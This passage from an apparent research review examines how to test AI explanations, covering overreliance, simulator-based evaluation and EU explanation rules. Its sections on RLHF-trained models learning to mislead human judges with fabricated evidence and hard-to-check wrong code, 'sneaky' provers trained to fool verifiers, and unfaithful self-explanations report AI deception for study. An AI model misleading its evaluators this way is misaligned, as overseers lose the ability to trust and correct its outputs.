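where *A*ₑ is accuracy with explanations and *A*꜀ accuracy without them. Explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which was 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. By the same formula, the people in Hong and Roth's study achieved (0.634 − 0.614)/(1 − 0.614), or about 5%. The tasks and models were too different for a direct comparison, but the strong results with language models don't show that people would benefit as much.

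Some models also answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next, which limits how well anyone can predict them. The researchers estimated that someone who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would still have achieved only 78% of the possible improvement. An experimenter should therefore ask the model each changed question several times and drop the questions it answers inconsistently, or at least report how many there were.

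Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain was 30% to 36% with the models' own explanations and 28% to 33% with the substitutes. The models' own explanations produced the larger gain in all five families, which they take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But around nine-tenths of the gain remained with the substitutes. A test with people could use the same substitution as a control, to separate what readers learn about a particular model from what they would learn from any reasonable argument for its answer.

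### Following a model's reasoning text

Many recent models write a long reasoning text before they answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in such a text influenced later ones. They used texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written while solving simple maths problems. To identify these influences, they deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence.

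In a preregistered study, 80 people with university degrees answered 50 questions about which of four sentences had influenced a later sentence in a model's text. As a hint, they saw the start of what the model wrote when the influential sentence was missing. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. People who spent longer on a question did no better. The most popular answer was right for only 40% of the questions. Accuracy was 38% on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 21%, which is below chance, on Qwen3's.

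One question shows why the task is so hard. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without that remark the model began a different sentence. Readers might well choose the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint. The test therefore partly measures whether people can predict what a model will write next, which is different from understanding its argument. It is good evidence that people can't reconstruct the process sentence by sentence, but weaker evidence that the text couldn't help them predict the model's answers.

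People also find raw reasoning text hard to read. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) showed each of 18 people DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as plain text and in two interactive displays that divided it into phases. The order of the formats varied between participants. People understood the reasoning more accurately and with less effort when they used the displays. However, the displays included summaries by another language model, which the plain text lacked, and the study measured understanding partly by how well people could summarise DeepSeek-R1's strategy. Adding the summaries to the plain text would have shown whether the interactive format itself helped.

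Summaries alone may account for much of the improvement. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated how easily they could follow each step. DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning scored 3.46, a summary of it 4.54, and an explanation written afterwards 4.28. Verifiably correct reasoning generated by an algorithm scored 4.84. Each format had its own study, so differences between participants may have contributed to the gaps in scores. A higher rating also doesn't show that a summary is accurate, and a summary may be easier to follow because it leaves out the model's false starts.

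### Training models to write solutions people can check

People can sometimes check a solution without knowing how the model found it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues call a solution legible if readers can tell whether it is correct. At OpenAI, they trained a model on school maths problems and gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution.

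When the researchers rewarded the model only for correct answers, it solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. The contractors judged these solutions more slowly and less accurately than the ones it wrote before this training.

The researchers then trained two models, a small verifier and a large prover. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. In its "helpful" role, the prover earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that did. After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions.

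After training, contractors could judge the helpful solutions about as well as those from before training, and the model solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the version trained only for correctness, a gap the researchers call a legibility tax. The sneaky solutions became harder for contractors to catch over the rounds, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Such a test needs wrong solutions as well as correct ones, because otherwise a reader who accepts everything gets a perfect score.

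More recently, researchers have looked for measures of legibility that take less work. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) scores reasoning text by its length, repetition, how often the model changes direction, and whether a weaker model can complete a half-finished text. A developer could compute these scores for thousands of texts, but would still need an experiment like Kirchner and colleagues' to find out whether texts that score well are easier for people to check.

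### Can an unfaithful explanation be informative?

A false reason, such as Cora's age, can still help people predict a model's decisions if it tends to go with the real one. Mayne and colleagues argue on similar grounds that people shouldn't discard self-explanations for being imperfect. They also treat predictive value as a measure of faithfulness, but their substitution experiment suggests that the two are different. A model with no access to another model's workings wrote explanations that were almost as useful for predicting that model as the model's own, so an explanation can be informative without describing what drove the output.

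Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that unfaithful explanations can give users unjustified confidence and hide how a model fails. Average accuracy can conceal this problem, because readers may predict routine cases well but be badly wrong about the ones that matter most.

Mayne and colleagues found an explanation that didn't match the model's behavior in a moral dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it continued straight or four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the men died both times. Across the models, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. Explanations provided 6% of the possible improvement for moral dilemmas, compared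 with 43% for predicting diabetes.

These models had no obvious incentive to hide their reasons. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether explanations would remain informative if a model had such an incentive, which is when its overseers would most need them to be. For ordinary use, an explanation that improves predictions is worth having even if it is partly invented. But someone looking for hidden bias needs to change the questions in a way that separates the stated reason from the suspected one, as swapping the men and women did.

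## Checking that an explanation does not persuade people of errors

An explanation can help people predict an AI system and still lead them to accept its mistakes. Suppose a bank shows its loan officers a model's recommendations and gives half of them the model's reasons too. It tests them only on applications where the model was right. Officers who see the reasons accept 95% of the recommendations, and the others accept 85%. The reasons may have helped officers recognise good recommendations, or they may have made every recommendation more convincing. The results would look the same either way, because accepting was always correct.

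The bank therefore has to include wrong recommendations, and report separately how often officers accept the right ones and the wrong ones.

### How a score can hide the problem

In this invented example, the model is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no decisions. Rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the correct decision.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 85% (68 of 80) | 95% (76 of 80) |
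| Wrong recommendations accepted | 40% (8 of 20) | 70% (14 of 20) |
| Correct decisions | 68 + 12 = 80 | 76 + 6 = 82 |

The explanations raise the score by two points, but with them the officers accept nearly twice as many of the model's mistakes. An officer who accepted everything without reading it would score 80, the same as the officers without explanations.

Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *r* the share of right recommendations that officers accept and *w* the share of wrong ones. Then

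score = *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*).

The explanations raise *r* by 10 points and *w* by 30, so they change the score by 10*a* − 30(1 − *a*) points. The score rises by two points if the model is right 80% of the time, stays the same at 75% and falls by ten points at 50%. Whether the same explanations look helpful or harmful therefore depends on how often the model is right.

If the bank includes extra wrong recommendations in the test to measure *w* more precisely, it can use the formula to calculate the score for the model's real accuracy. This works only if the extra mistakes haven't made officers suspicious.

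Reporting *r* − *w* also helps, because the difference measures how well people distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones. Here it falls from 45 points to 25. If both rates had risen by ten points, the officers would have followed the model more often without getting any better at judging it.

The score also weights all errors equally. With explanations, the officers wrongly accept six more recommendations and wrongly reject eight fewer. If a wrong acceptance costs the bank more than four-thirds as much as a wrong rejection, the explanations do more harm than good.

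### Measuring overreliance

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines overreliance as the share of an AI's wrong outputs that people accept (*w* in the example). Underreliance is rejecting correct outputs.

Agreeing with an AI isn't always the same as relying on it. As *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out, agreement alone doesn't show how the advice influenced people. An officer who goes along with a wrong refusal might have refused the applicant anyway. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses two methods to allow for this. If participants decide before they see the advice, the experimenter can count only the cases where they disagreed with the AI at first. Otherwise, the experimenter can compare them with a group that has no AI:

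share persuaded = (agreement with advice − agreement without advice) / (1 − agreement without advice).

Suppose that, in the invented example, 30% of officers working alone would make the same mistakes as the model. Bare recommendations then persuaded (40 − 30)/70, or 14%, of the officers who would otherwise have decided correctly, and recommendations with explanations persuaded (70 − 30)/70, or 57%.

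Asking for a first decision may make people reluctant to change it. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023), 80 people guessed whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last, then saw the guesses of a supposed AI that was right half the time. Half of them also saw plausible explanations that ChatGPT had written based on randomly chosen lines of the lyrics. When the AI disagreed with them, people in both groups switched to its answer only about 8% of the time. Those who saw explanations reported slightly more trust in the AI, but fewer of them ever switched (seven, compared with ten). This is weak evidence, because only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, but it is a reason not to measure persuasion by stated trust.

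*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people adjusted to an adviser's quality only if they learned the true answer after each question. Without that feedback, an AI that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, so a test that reveals the answer after every case could make overreliance look rarer than it would be at the bank.

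### Following the AI more often

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) describes an early experiment that compared how people made decisions without AI, with an AI's prediction, and with a prediction plus an explanation. Of the 300 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, half predicted whether people had high incomes and half predicted whether defendants would reoffend. The AI was right about 84% of the time on incomes and about 69% of the time on reoffending. The explanations were rules listing the details that were enough to determine the AI's prediction. Everyone judged 50 cases and learned the true answer after each.

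People did significantly better on the income task with the AI than without it, whether or not they saw explanations. No group did significantly better than another on the reoffending task. Explanations added no significant benefit in either task.

People followed the AI's correct predictions more often than its wrong ones, and explanations did not significantly change how often they followed the AI. Only 14 of the 200 people who had an AI were more accurate than it. With 50 people per group, though, the experiment could have missed a small benefit or harm.

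A newer experiment looks more like the invented example. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether used cars were overpriced. GPT-5.1 gave a verdict on each car, and the researchers chose the cars so that it was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photos alone and on the specifications alone, some saw explanations, and some saw both.

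| Shown with the overall verdict | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| Explanation | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| Separate verdicts and explanations | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

The more people saw, the more often they decided correctly. But *r* − *w* was about 12 points whether they saw only the overall verdict or everything. People who saw more did better mostly because they more often followed the AI, which was right 75% of the time and better at the task than they were.

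When the separate verdicts agreed, people who could see them accepted 80% of the right verdicts instead of 71%, but rejected only 25% of the wrong ones instead of 37.5%. The AI was no more reliable in those cases. Showing the separate verdicts made almost no difference when they conflicted. Mishra and colleagues suggest that people took agreement as independent confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same model.

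It is less clear whether the explanations helped people judge the AI. They significantly increased acceptance of right verdicts but not of wrong ones, though the estimate for wrong verdicts is much less precise because each person saw only about four of them. When the researchers compared the two effects directly, they found no significant difference.

### Wrong reasons for right answers

An explanation can also mislead people when the AI's answer is right. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Explanations considered harmful* (2024), gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles with answers from a simulated ChatGPT. Thirteen answers were right, but six of these came with irrelevant or false reasons. In one puzzle, the AI correctly chose "flowers" as the odd word out but explained that the other words were colours, when they were all names of flowers.

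Students were significantly less accurate when a right answer came with a bad reason than when it came with a good one. Their confidence was not significantly lower, which the researchers take as a sign that the students hadn't noticed the bad reasoning. The study was too small to show that confidence stayed the same (*p* = .086), and the good and bad reasons came with different puzzles, which may have differed in difficulty. Still, the study shows why experimenters should also check for underreliance, since a bad explanation can lead people to reject a right answer.

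People may also accept a correct answer but learn something false from its explanation. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested this with 160 people who had to tell Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian buildings apart. Participants classified six pictures alone, then twelve with or without the AI's help, then another six alone. The AI's answers were always right, but in one group its explanations described features of the wrong style.

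| Accuracy | During the help | Alone afterwards | Change from first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 points |
| AI's answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 points |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 points |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 points |

The paper's abstract says that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task themselves, but the results do not support so strong a claim. After the AI's help ended, the group given incorrect explanations did not score significantly lower than any other group. It scored nine points lower than the group given correct explanations, but it had already scored about seven points lower before anyone saw the AI.

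The evidence that people learned false reasons is somewhat better. When participants described the three styles in their own words, those who had seen incorrect explanations scored 54.6%, significantly lower than the 62.4% scored by those who had seen only the AI's answers. Participants who had seen correct explanations scored 60.0%, but the difference between them and the incorrect-explanation group was not significant after correction for multiple tests. A bank could run a similar check at the end of its test by asking officers to decide some cases without the model and give their reasons.

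### Models trained to win approval

Explanations may be more likely to persuade people of errors when developers train a model on people's approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If raters miss a mistake, the training rewards the model for making it, a danger that Critch and Krueger worried about.

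Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made people worse at judging its outputs. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the story in front of them. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program worked, and they could run it. The researchers trained the reading model with two different sources of reward. For programming, they imitated human judgment by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests.

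The table shows how often people accepted wrong outputs. To make the comparison fair, it covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Wrong outputs accepted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward based on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward based on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

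Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the model's accuracy hardly improved. After training, the reading model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programs became harder to read, and incorrect ones often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on programs written after training than on earlier ones, so lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes.

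Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the training code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. The code cut the stories so short that the model being trained lacked the information to answer about 87% of the questions, and the model that assigned the rewards never saw the stories. This left the model being trained with little to learn except how to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three training runs with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

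Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the test on people, so the finding that readers accepted more wrong answers from the trained model still stands, but it is now in doubt whether ordinary training would have this effect. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but think the experiment exaggerated the result. For someone testing explanations, the most useful part of Wen and colleagues' design is the comparison on shared mistakes, because it distinguishes a model that is right more often from one that is more convincing when it is wrong.

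### When explanations reduce overreliance

Explanations that make checking easy can help people catch errors. Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this in five studies in which 731 people had to solve mazes. A simulated AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. Four options are better than two for measuring overreliance, because someone who guesses will agree with a wrong suggestion only 25% of the time instead of 50%.

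In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. In large mazes, which measured 50 squares by 50, it reduced overreliance and, in an exploratory analysis, also improved accuracy. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the effort of solving the problem themselves and the risk of accepting the answer unchecked. A small maze is easy to solve without help, so the path saves little effort. In a large maze, following the path is much easier than searching for the exit.

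The other studies support this account. When the explanation was a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which is tedious to follow, people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as they did without an explanation. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. An experiment that doesn't pay for accuracy may therefore find more overreliance than would occur among people with something at stake.

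The results for used cars may have been so different because the explanations were harder to check. A paragraph about a car's mileage and condition doesn't show what the car is worth, whereas a path through a wall proves that the AI is wrong. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, too, some explanations were better than others at helping people recognise errors. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on a language model, while sources helped them reject its wrong answers.

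The mazes were a favourable case because the explanation always exposed the mistake. A real system might draw a plausible path to the wrong exit. Before a test, the experimenter should check whether a careful reader could use the explanations of wrong outputs to find the errors. If not, the explanations are unlikely to reduce overreliance, however clear they are.

### Human experts and lay judges

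Explanations by an AI that knows much more than its users are harder to study, because the experimenter may not know when the AI is wrong either. One proposal is to let human experts play the part of the AI. They advise a judge who has to answer a difficult question about a subject he or she knows little about. For example, physicists might advise a student who has to predict the result of an experiment. The experts try to be as convincing as possible, whether or not they are honest, and the judge can influence them only through rewards. In one arrangement, one expert recommends an answer, another argues against it, and the one the judge finds more persuasive gets a reward.

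The experimenter then checks the judge's answer against the truth or what the experts really think. The same experts should face several judges, so that they have time to learn which tricks work. The method tests whether people can evaluate explanations from someone who knows more than they do, but not whether an AI can put its own reasoning into words, which may be harder for a system that thinks very differently from people.

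Experiments of this kind have had mixed results. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues asked people who had read a long text to write convincing arguments for right and wrong answers to questions about it. The arguments did not help people who hadn't read the whole text choose the right answer, but extracts from the text did.

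Longer exchanges worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), judges could question the experts over several rounds, and the experts could reveal short quotations from the text. Judges were right 84% of the time when two experts argued for opposite answers, and 74% when they heard only one expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) replaced the experts with language models. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the text nor any arguments.

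An ordinary explanation is more like the single expert, since nobody argues the other side. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that a lone AI adviser was as persuasive when it argued for false claims as for true ones, unless people could converse with it and were already confident of the true answer. A bank that tests explanations only on experienced officers could therefore miss the harm to new officers, who have less knowledge to help them recognize a convincing mistake.

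## Using language models in place of participants

A bank with 20 drafts of its letter would need about 2,000 people to test them all, so it may want to use a language model instead. The language model, called a simulator, does the forward simulation task twice, once after studying past decisions with their letters and once after studying the decisions alone. The letters' score is the difference in accuracy between the two attempts.

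*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used this method to compare explanations of text classifiers, such as one that sorts short biographies by profession. The explanations listed concepts that the classifier seemed to use, each represented by a few words. In the fullest version of the test, the simulator first read a description of the task and the most important concepts for each profession. It next saw 20 biographies with the classifier's answers and the concepts behind them. It then predicted the classifier's answers for 20 new biographies without explanations.

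GPT-4o-mini took the test in 24,560 combinations of dataset, classifier, explanation method and prompt. It made almost half a million predictions for about $7 in total. At the rate Colin and colleagues paid in their heatmap experiment ($1.40 for 21 predictions), the same number of predictions from people would have cost over $30,000.

Overall, three of the five methods for finding concepts did better than no explanation, and two did worse. The ranking was almost the same when two Gemini models were used as simulators on a smaller set of tests. But different simulators can give similar results that still differ from people's, and Poché and colleagues concede they have no proof that people would produce the same ranking.

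### Simulators that solve the task themselves

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché and a partly different team later reported two serious faults in this method. They repeated the experiment with new classifiers and four other simulators, and also tested highlighted words and written reasons as explanations.

The first fault is that simulators often answered from their own knowledge. The classifier was wrong on half of the test cases, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would have scored 50%. Yet simulators scored above 70% on several datasets when they were given only the task and the class names, without examples or explanations. To reach 70%, they must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's errors (0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%), probably because the same texts misled both. A simulator can therefore do well without learning anything about the classifier,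 even when the test balances right and wrong outputs.

The experimenter measures how much explanations improve predictions, so a high starting score is a bigger problem when explanations add little. For three of the four simulators, concepts typically added only one to three points. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, mostly did worse with explanations. On average, any two versions of the prompt led to the same prediction 77% to 90% of the time, even when one contained explanations and the other only the class names.

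One comparison suggests that the explanations did contain useful information. When the classifier had to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart, one method described the "dentist" class with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another offered only "Scholarship", "Professor" and similar words as evidence against it. Yet simulators scored 71.2% with either method. Telling them explicitly to reproduce the classifier's answers, even when they disagreed, generally lowered their scores. The researchers still treat the shortcut as a hypothesis, because small gains don't prove that the simulators ignored the explanations.

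### Hiding the class names

*ConSim* had tried to prevent this shortcut by replacing class names with labels such as "Class_0". A simulator then has to work out what the labels mean from the examples and explanations. In the original experiment, explanations clearly helped only when the class names were replaced.

The later study exposed a second fault by adding a fake explanation method that only named the class. For a biography that the classifier had labelled "Class_0", the explanation might be "surgeon". This doesn't describe how the classifier recognises surgeons, but it reveals what "Class_0" means, so the simulator can go back to solving the task itself. The fake method beat every real one by at least 2.2 points, and beat giving no explanation by 13.8 points. When the class names were visible, it beat giving no explanation by only 0.2 points.

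This fault can occur even when the explanation of the test case is hidden, unlike the label leakage that can spoil tests on people. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't fully solve it, because a phrase like "operating theatre" identifies a surgeon almost as well.

The researchers make five recommendations:

- Include a large share of the tested system's errors.
- Add a fake method that only reveals the labels, and check that real methods beat it.
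- Use several simulators, preferably capable ones, and report their results separately.
- Repeat the test often enough for stable results, and report the size of each effect as well as its significance.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't easily solve from prior knowledge.

The last is probably the most important. The study's clearest gains came from a task with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where simulators did worse without help.

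All the simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, so larger models may use explanations better. They also store more knowledge, so explanations have less to add. The stronger of Hong and Roth's two model judges, for example, gained much less from explanations than the weaker one.

### How closely simulators and people agree

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) makes the most direct comparison between a language model and human participants. GPT-4 and ten people predicted how another language model would answer yes-or-no questions about topics such as hiring decisions. The questions had no objectively right answer, so knowing the facts gave no advantage. GPT-4 and the people saw the same ten examples for each question, with one of four kinds of explanation or none.

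Overall, no kind of explanation clearly helped either GPT-4 or the people. But on hiring decisions, some explanations helped people but not GPT-4. GPT-4 predicted better than people in almost every condition. Each person worked for 40 hours, so fatigue may explain part of the difference. Mills and colleagues conclude that their automated test is more likely to miss a useful explanation than to approve a useless one.

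In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) had seven language models take a published test in place of the original participants. Those participants had read explanations of an app's decisions about whether drivers were over the alcohol limit or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe. They rated how helpful the explanations were, predicted new decisions and stated their confidence. The two best language models reproduced six of the nine statistical results. All seven matched people best on predictions and worst on confidence. The smaller of two Llama models matched people more often than the larger one.

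In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) compared 14 language models with the results of five published studies. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average correlation was 0.65.

| What people did in the original study | Versions ranked | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Improved a diabetes classifier | 3 | 0.57 |
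| Learned to predict who was over the alcohol limit | 3 | 0.71 |
| Judged people's incomes | 3 | 0.67 |
| Rated their interest in a recommended film | 6 | 0.76 |
| Rated plans for getting a loan | – | 0.51 |

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. With three versions, a random ranking has a one in six chance of matching people's ranking exactly and an even chance of a correlation of at least 0.5. The loan figure shows that language models, like people, were less willing to follow plans that required bigger changes, but it doesn't compare rankings. Kenny and colleagues also had to reconstruct or replace much of the original material, and they treated the human rankings as certain. In the alcohol study, people's average scores were close, at 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0%, so another group of people might well have produced a different order.

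Still, eight of the 14 language models reproduced that order exactly, whereas random rankings would have produced two or three matches on average. Results varied by task even for the same language model. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the human ranking in two studies but reversed two of the three comparisons in the diabetes study.

Kenny and colleagues explain why a ranking can survive even when the scores are wrong. If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the simulator's errors for two explanations, and *d* is the true difference between people's average scores, the order is safe whenever

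|*e*₁ − *e*₂| < |*d*|.

A simulator can get people's scores wrong and still identify the better explanation. If people score 70% with one letter and 60% with another, a simulator that scores 85% and 75% is wrong by 15 points both times but gets the order right. One that scores 75% and 78% is closer to people's scores on average but picks the wrong letter. Large differences between explanations are easier to reproduce than small ones because errors are less likely to reverse them. Kenny and colleagues found that this was generally true in four of the studies. They left out the one on loan plans because it had no comparable averages. Similarly, *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that language models could show whether an effect existed and in which direction, but not reliably how large it was.

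### What simulators miss

A simulator's success is weak evidence that an explanation is clear to people. Mills and colleagues invented a simple system and gave GPT-4 the system's numerical weights and its scores for many possible inputs. This cut GPT-4's prediction error by 70%, more than a description in words did, but few people could do the arithmetic in their heads. A simulator reads its whole prompt, whereas many of Spillner and colleagues' participants spent less than five seconds on an explanation. It also doesn't get tired or bored if each question starts a new conversation.

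Language models also differ from human participants in prior knowledge. Kenny and colleagues excluded a second version of the income study, which used biographies, from their main results because the language models did so well without help. A model used to simulate participants may also have been trained on the published study it is supposed to replicate.

Asking one language model the same question 1,000 times doesn't produce 1,000 different readers. Experimenters can tell it to play a retiree or a loan officer, but *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues in which different language models gave very different answers when given the same role descriptions. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) found that language models and people reacted differently to small changes in wording that greatly altered the meaning.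 So a bank should be wary of using a language model to choose between two letters that differ by one word.

### Suitable uses

Simulators are useful for finding faults in a test before people take it, which is also the purpose of *UnexpectedParrots*. If a simulator answers the comprehension questions correctly without seeing the letter, the questions may be too easy to guess. If it can't predict any of the test cases even with the letter, the letter may not contain the necessary information. People should still try the questions, because a simulator may understand an instruction that confuses people.

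Simulators can also help narrow a long list of explanations. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) examines this use during prototyping. An explanation is safest to discard if it didn't help the simulator even though the simulator had room to improve and other explanations helped it. If the simulator predicts almost everything correctly without explanations, a lack of improvement is no reason to discard any of them.

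People are needed to establish that an explanation is clear, and to find out how much it helps them, how confident it makes them, and whether it leads them to accept errors. They are also needed for the final choice between good explanations, where the differences are likely to be small.

### Validating a simulator on people

Before relying on a simulator to discard drafts, the bank can check it against a smaller test on people:

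1. Run the simulator on all 20 drafts, on plain refusals without reasons, and on a fake explanation that only reveals labels.
2. Set a rule for discarding drafts, such as a gain of less than three points over plain refusals.
3. Randomly choose some drafts that the rule would keep and some that it would discard.
4. Test these drafts and the plain refusals on people, using the same applications and instructions.
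5. Compare the gains, and check whether the discarded drafts really were poor.

Participants who secretly use AI would spoil this check, because the bank would be comparing one language model with another.

Suppose 100 people see each version, with these results:

| Version | People's accuracy | Gain | Simulator's accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | 60% | – | 74% | – |
| Draft A | 72% | +12 | 80% | +6 |
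| Draft B | 68% | +8 | 81% | +7 |
| Draft C | 61% | +1 | 75% | +1 |
| Draft D | 57% | −3 | 74% | 0 |

The rule keeps A and B and discards C and D. People's scores average 11 points higher for A and B than for C and D, with a 95% interval from 7 to 15 if the standard deviation of scores is 20 points. The simulator has therefore separated the better pair from the worse one, but it understates the gains from A and B and doesn't indicate that D might do harm. It also ranks B above A, and people's scores for these two are too close to show whether that is a mistake.

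Two discarded drafts are too few to show that the rule is safe. Even if 40% of the drafts it discards were useful, there would be a 36% chance (0.6²) that both tested drafts were poor. With six discarded drafts, that chance falls below 5%. Testing six discarded drafts, two good drafts and the plain refusal takes 900 people, compared with 2,100 for a full test.

If the bank also wants to use the simulator to find out which applications confuse people, it needs to compare the simulator's individual answers with people's. A suitable benchmark is how often people agree with each other. In the study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with people about as much as they agreed with each other on what an explanation implied. The bank should report kappa as well as the correlation between scores, because a simulator can follow people's overall pattern closely and still give different answers in many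 individual cases. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026), which concerns judgments of chatbot answers, reports a correlation of 0.963 between GPT-4o's scores and people's, but a kappa of only 0.626.

Schröder and colleagues recommend validating language models against people for every new application. The bank should therefore repeat this validation if it changes the simulator, the type of explanation or the intended readers.

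## Setting a pass mark and judging a finished study

Suppose 84% of participants can correctly say why the bank refused Cora. The developer of the letters thinks this is enough, but an auditor asks what result would have been too low. None of the official and semi-official texts below sets a numerical threshold, so the developer has to choose one and defend it.

### What official texts require

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. Its "meaningful" principle is that the intended readers should be able to understand a system's explanations. A separate principle, explanation accuracy, covers whether an explanation correctly reflects how the system reached its output, so a clear but false explanation would satisfy the first principle and fail the second.

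*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, gives developers and auditors more practical instructions. Requirement TR-R-UA-ME-07 calls for tests of whether explanations are clear and comprehensible, and suggests a study with human testers. The developer must justify the questions and document how many testers took part, how it selected them, their qualifications and the results. The testers' qualifications should roughly match those of the expected readers.

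The catalogue's suggested criterion is that "a significant proportion" of the testers confirm that the explanations are clear, but it doesn't define that proportion. A developer could meet the criterion just by asking people whether they found the letter clear. The requirement doesn't mention comprehension questions or a control group. A separate requirement covers faithfulness, especially in cases the system gets wrong.

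Charité's *User-Centered Evaluation (Human-AI Collaboration)*, a testing service for medical AI, is no more specific. The service treats it as a good sign if the intended users can understand explanations without expertise in AI, and as a bad sign if they misinterpret them. Studies with users are optional.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a binding law, gives people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that made a decision about them. The explanations must cover the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements (European Commission, *Article 86*). The right covers decisions that significantly affect a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment (National Law Review).

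The European Commission's *Article 13* is about organisations that use AI systems, such as the bank. High-risk systems must be transparent enough for these organisations to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and must come with clear instructions. According to the European Commission, Article 50 requires organisations to disclose certain uses of AI. It does not require them to give reasons for decisions.

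| Text | Who should understand | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
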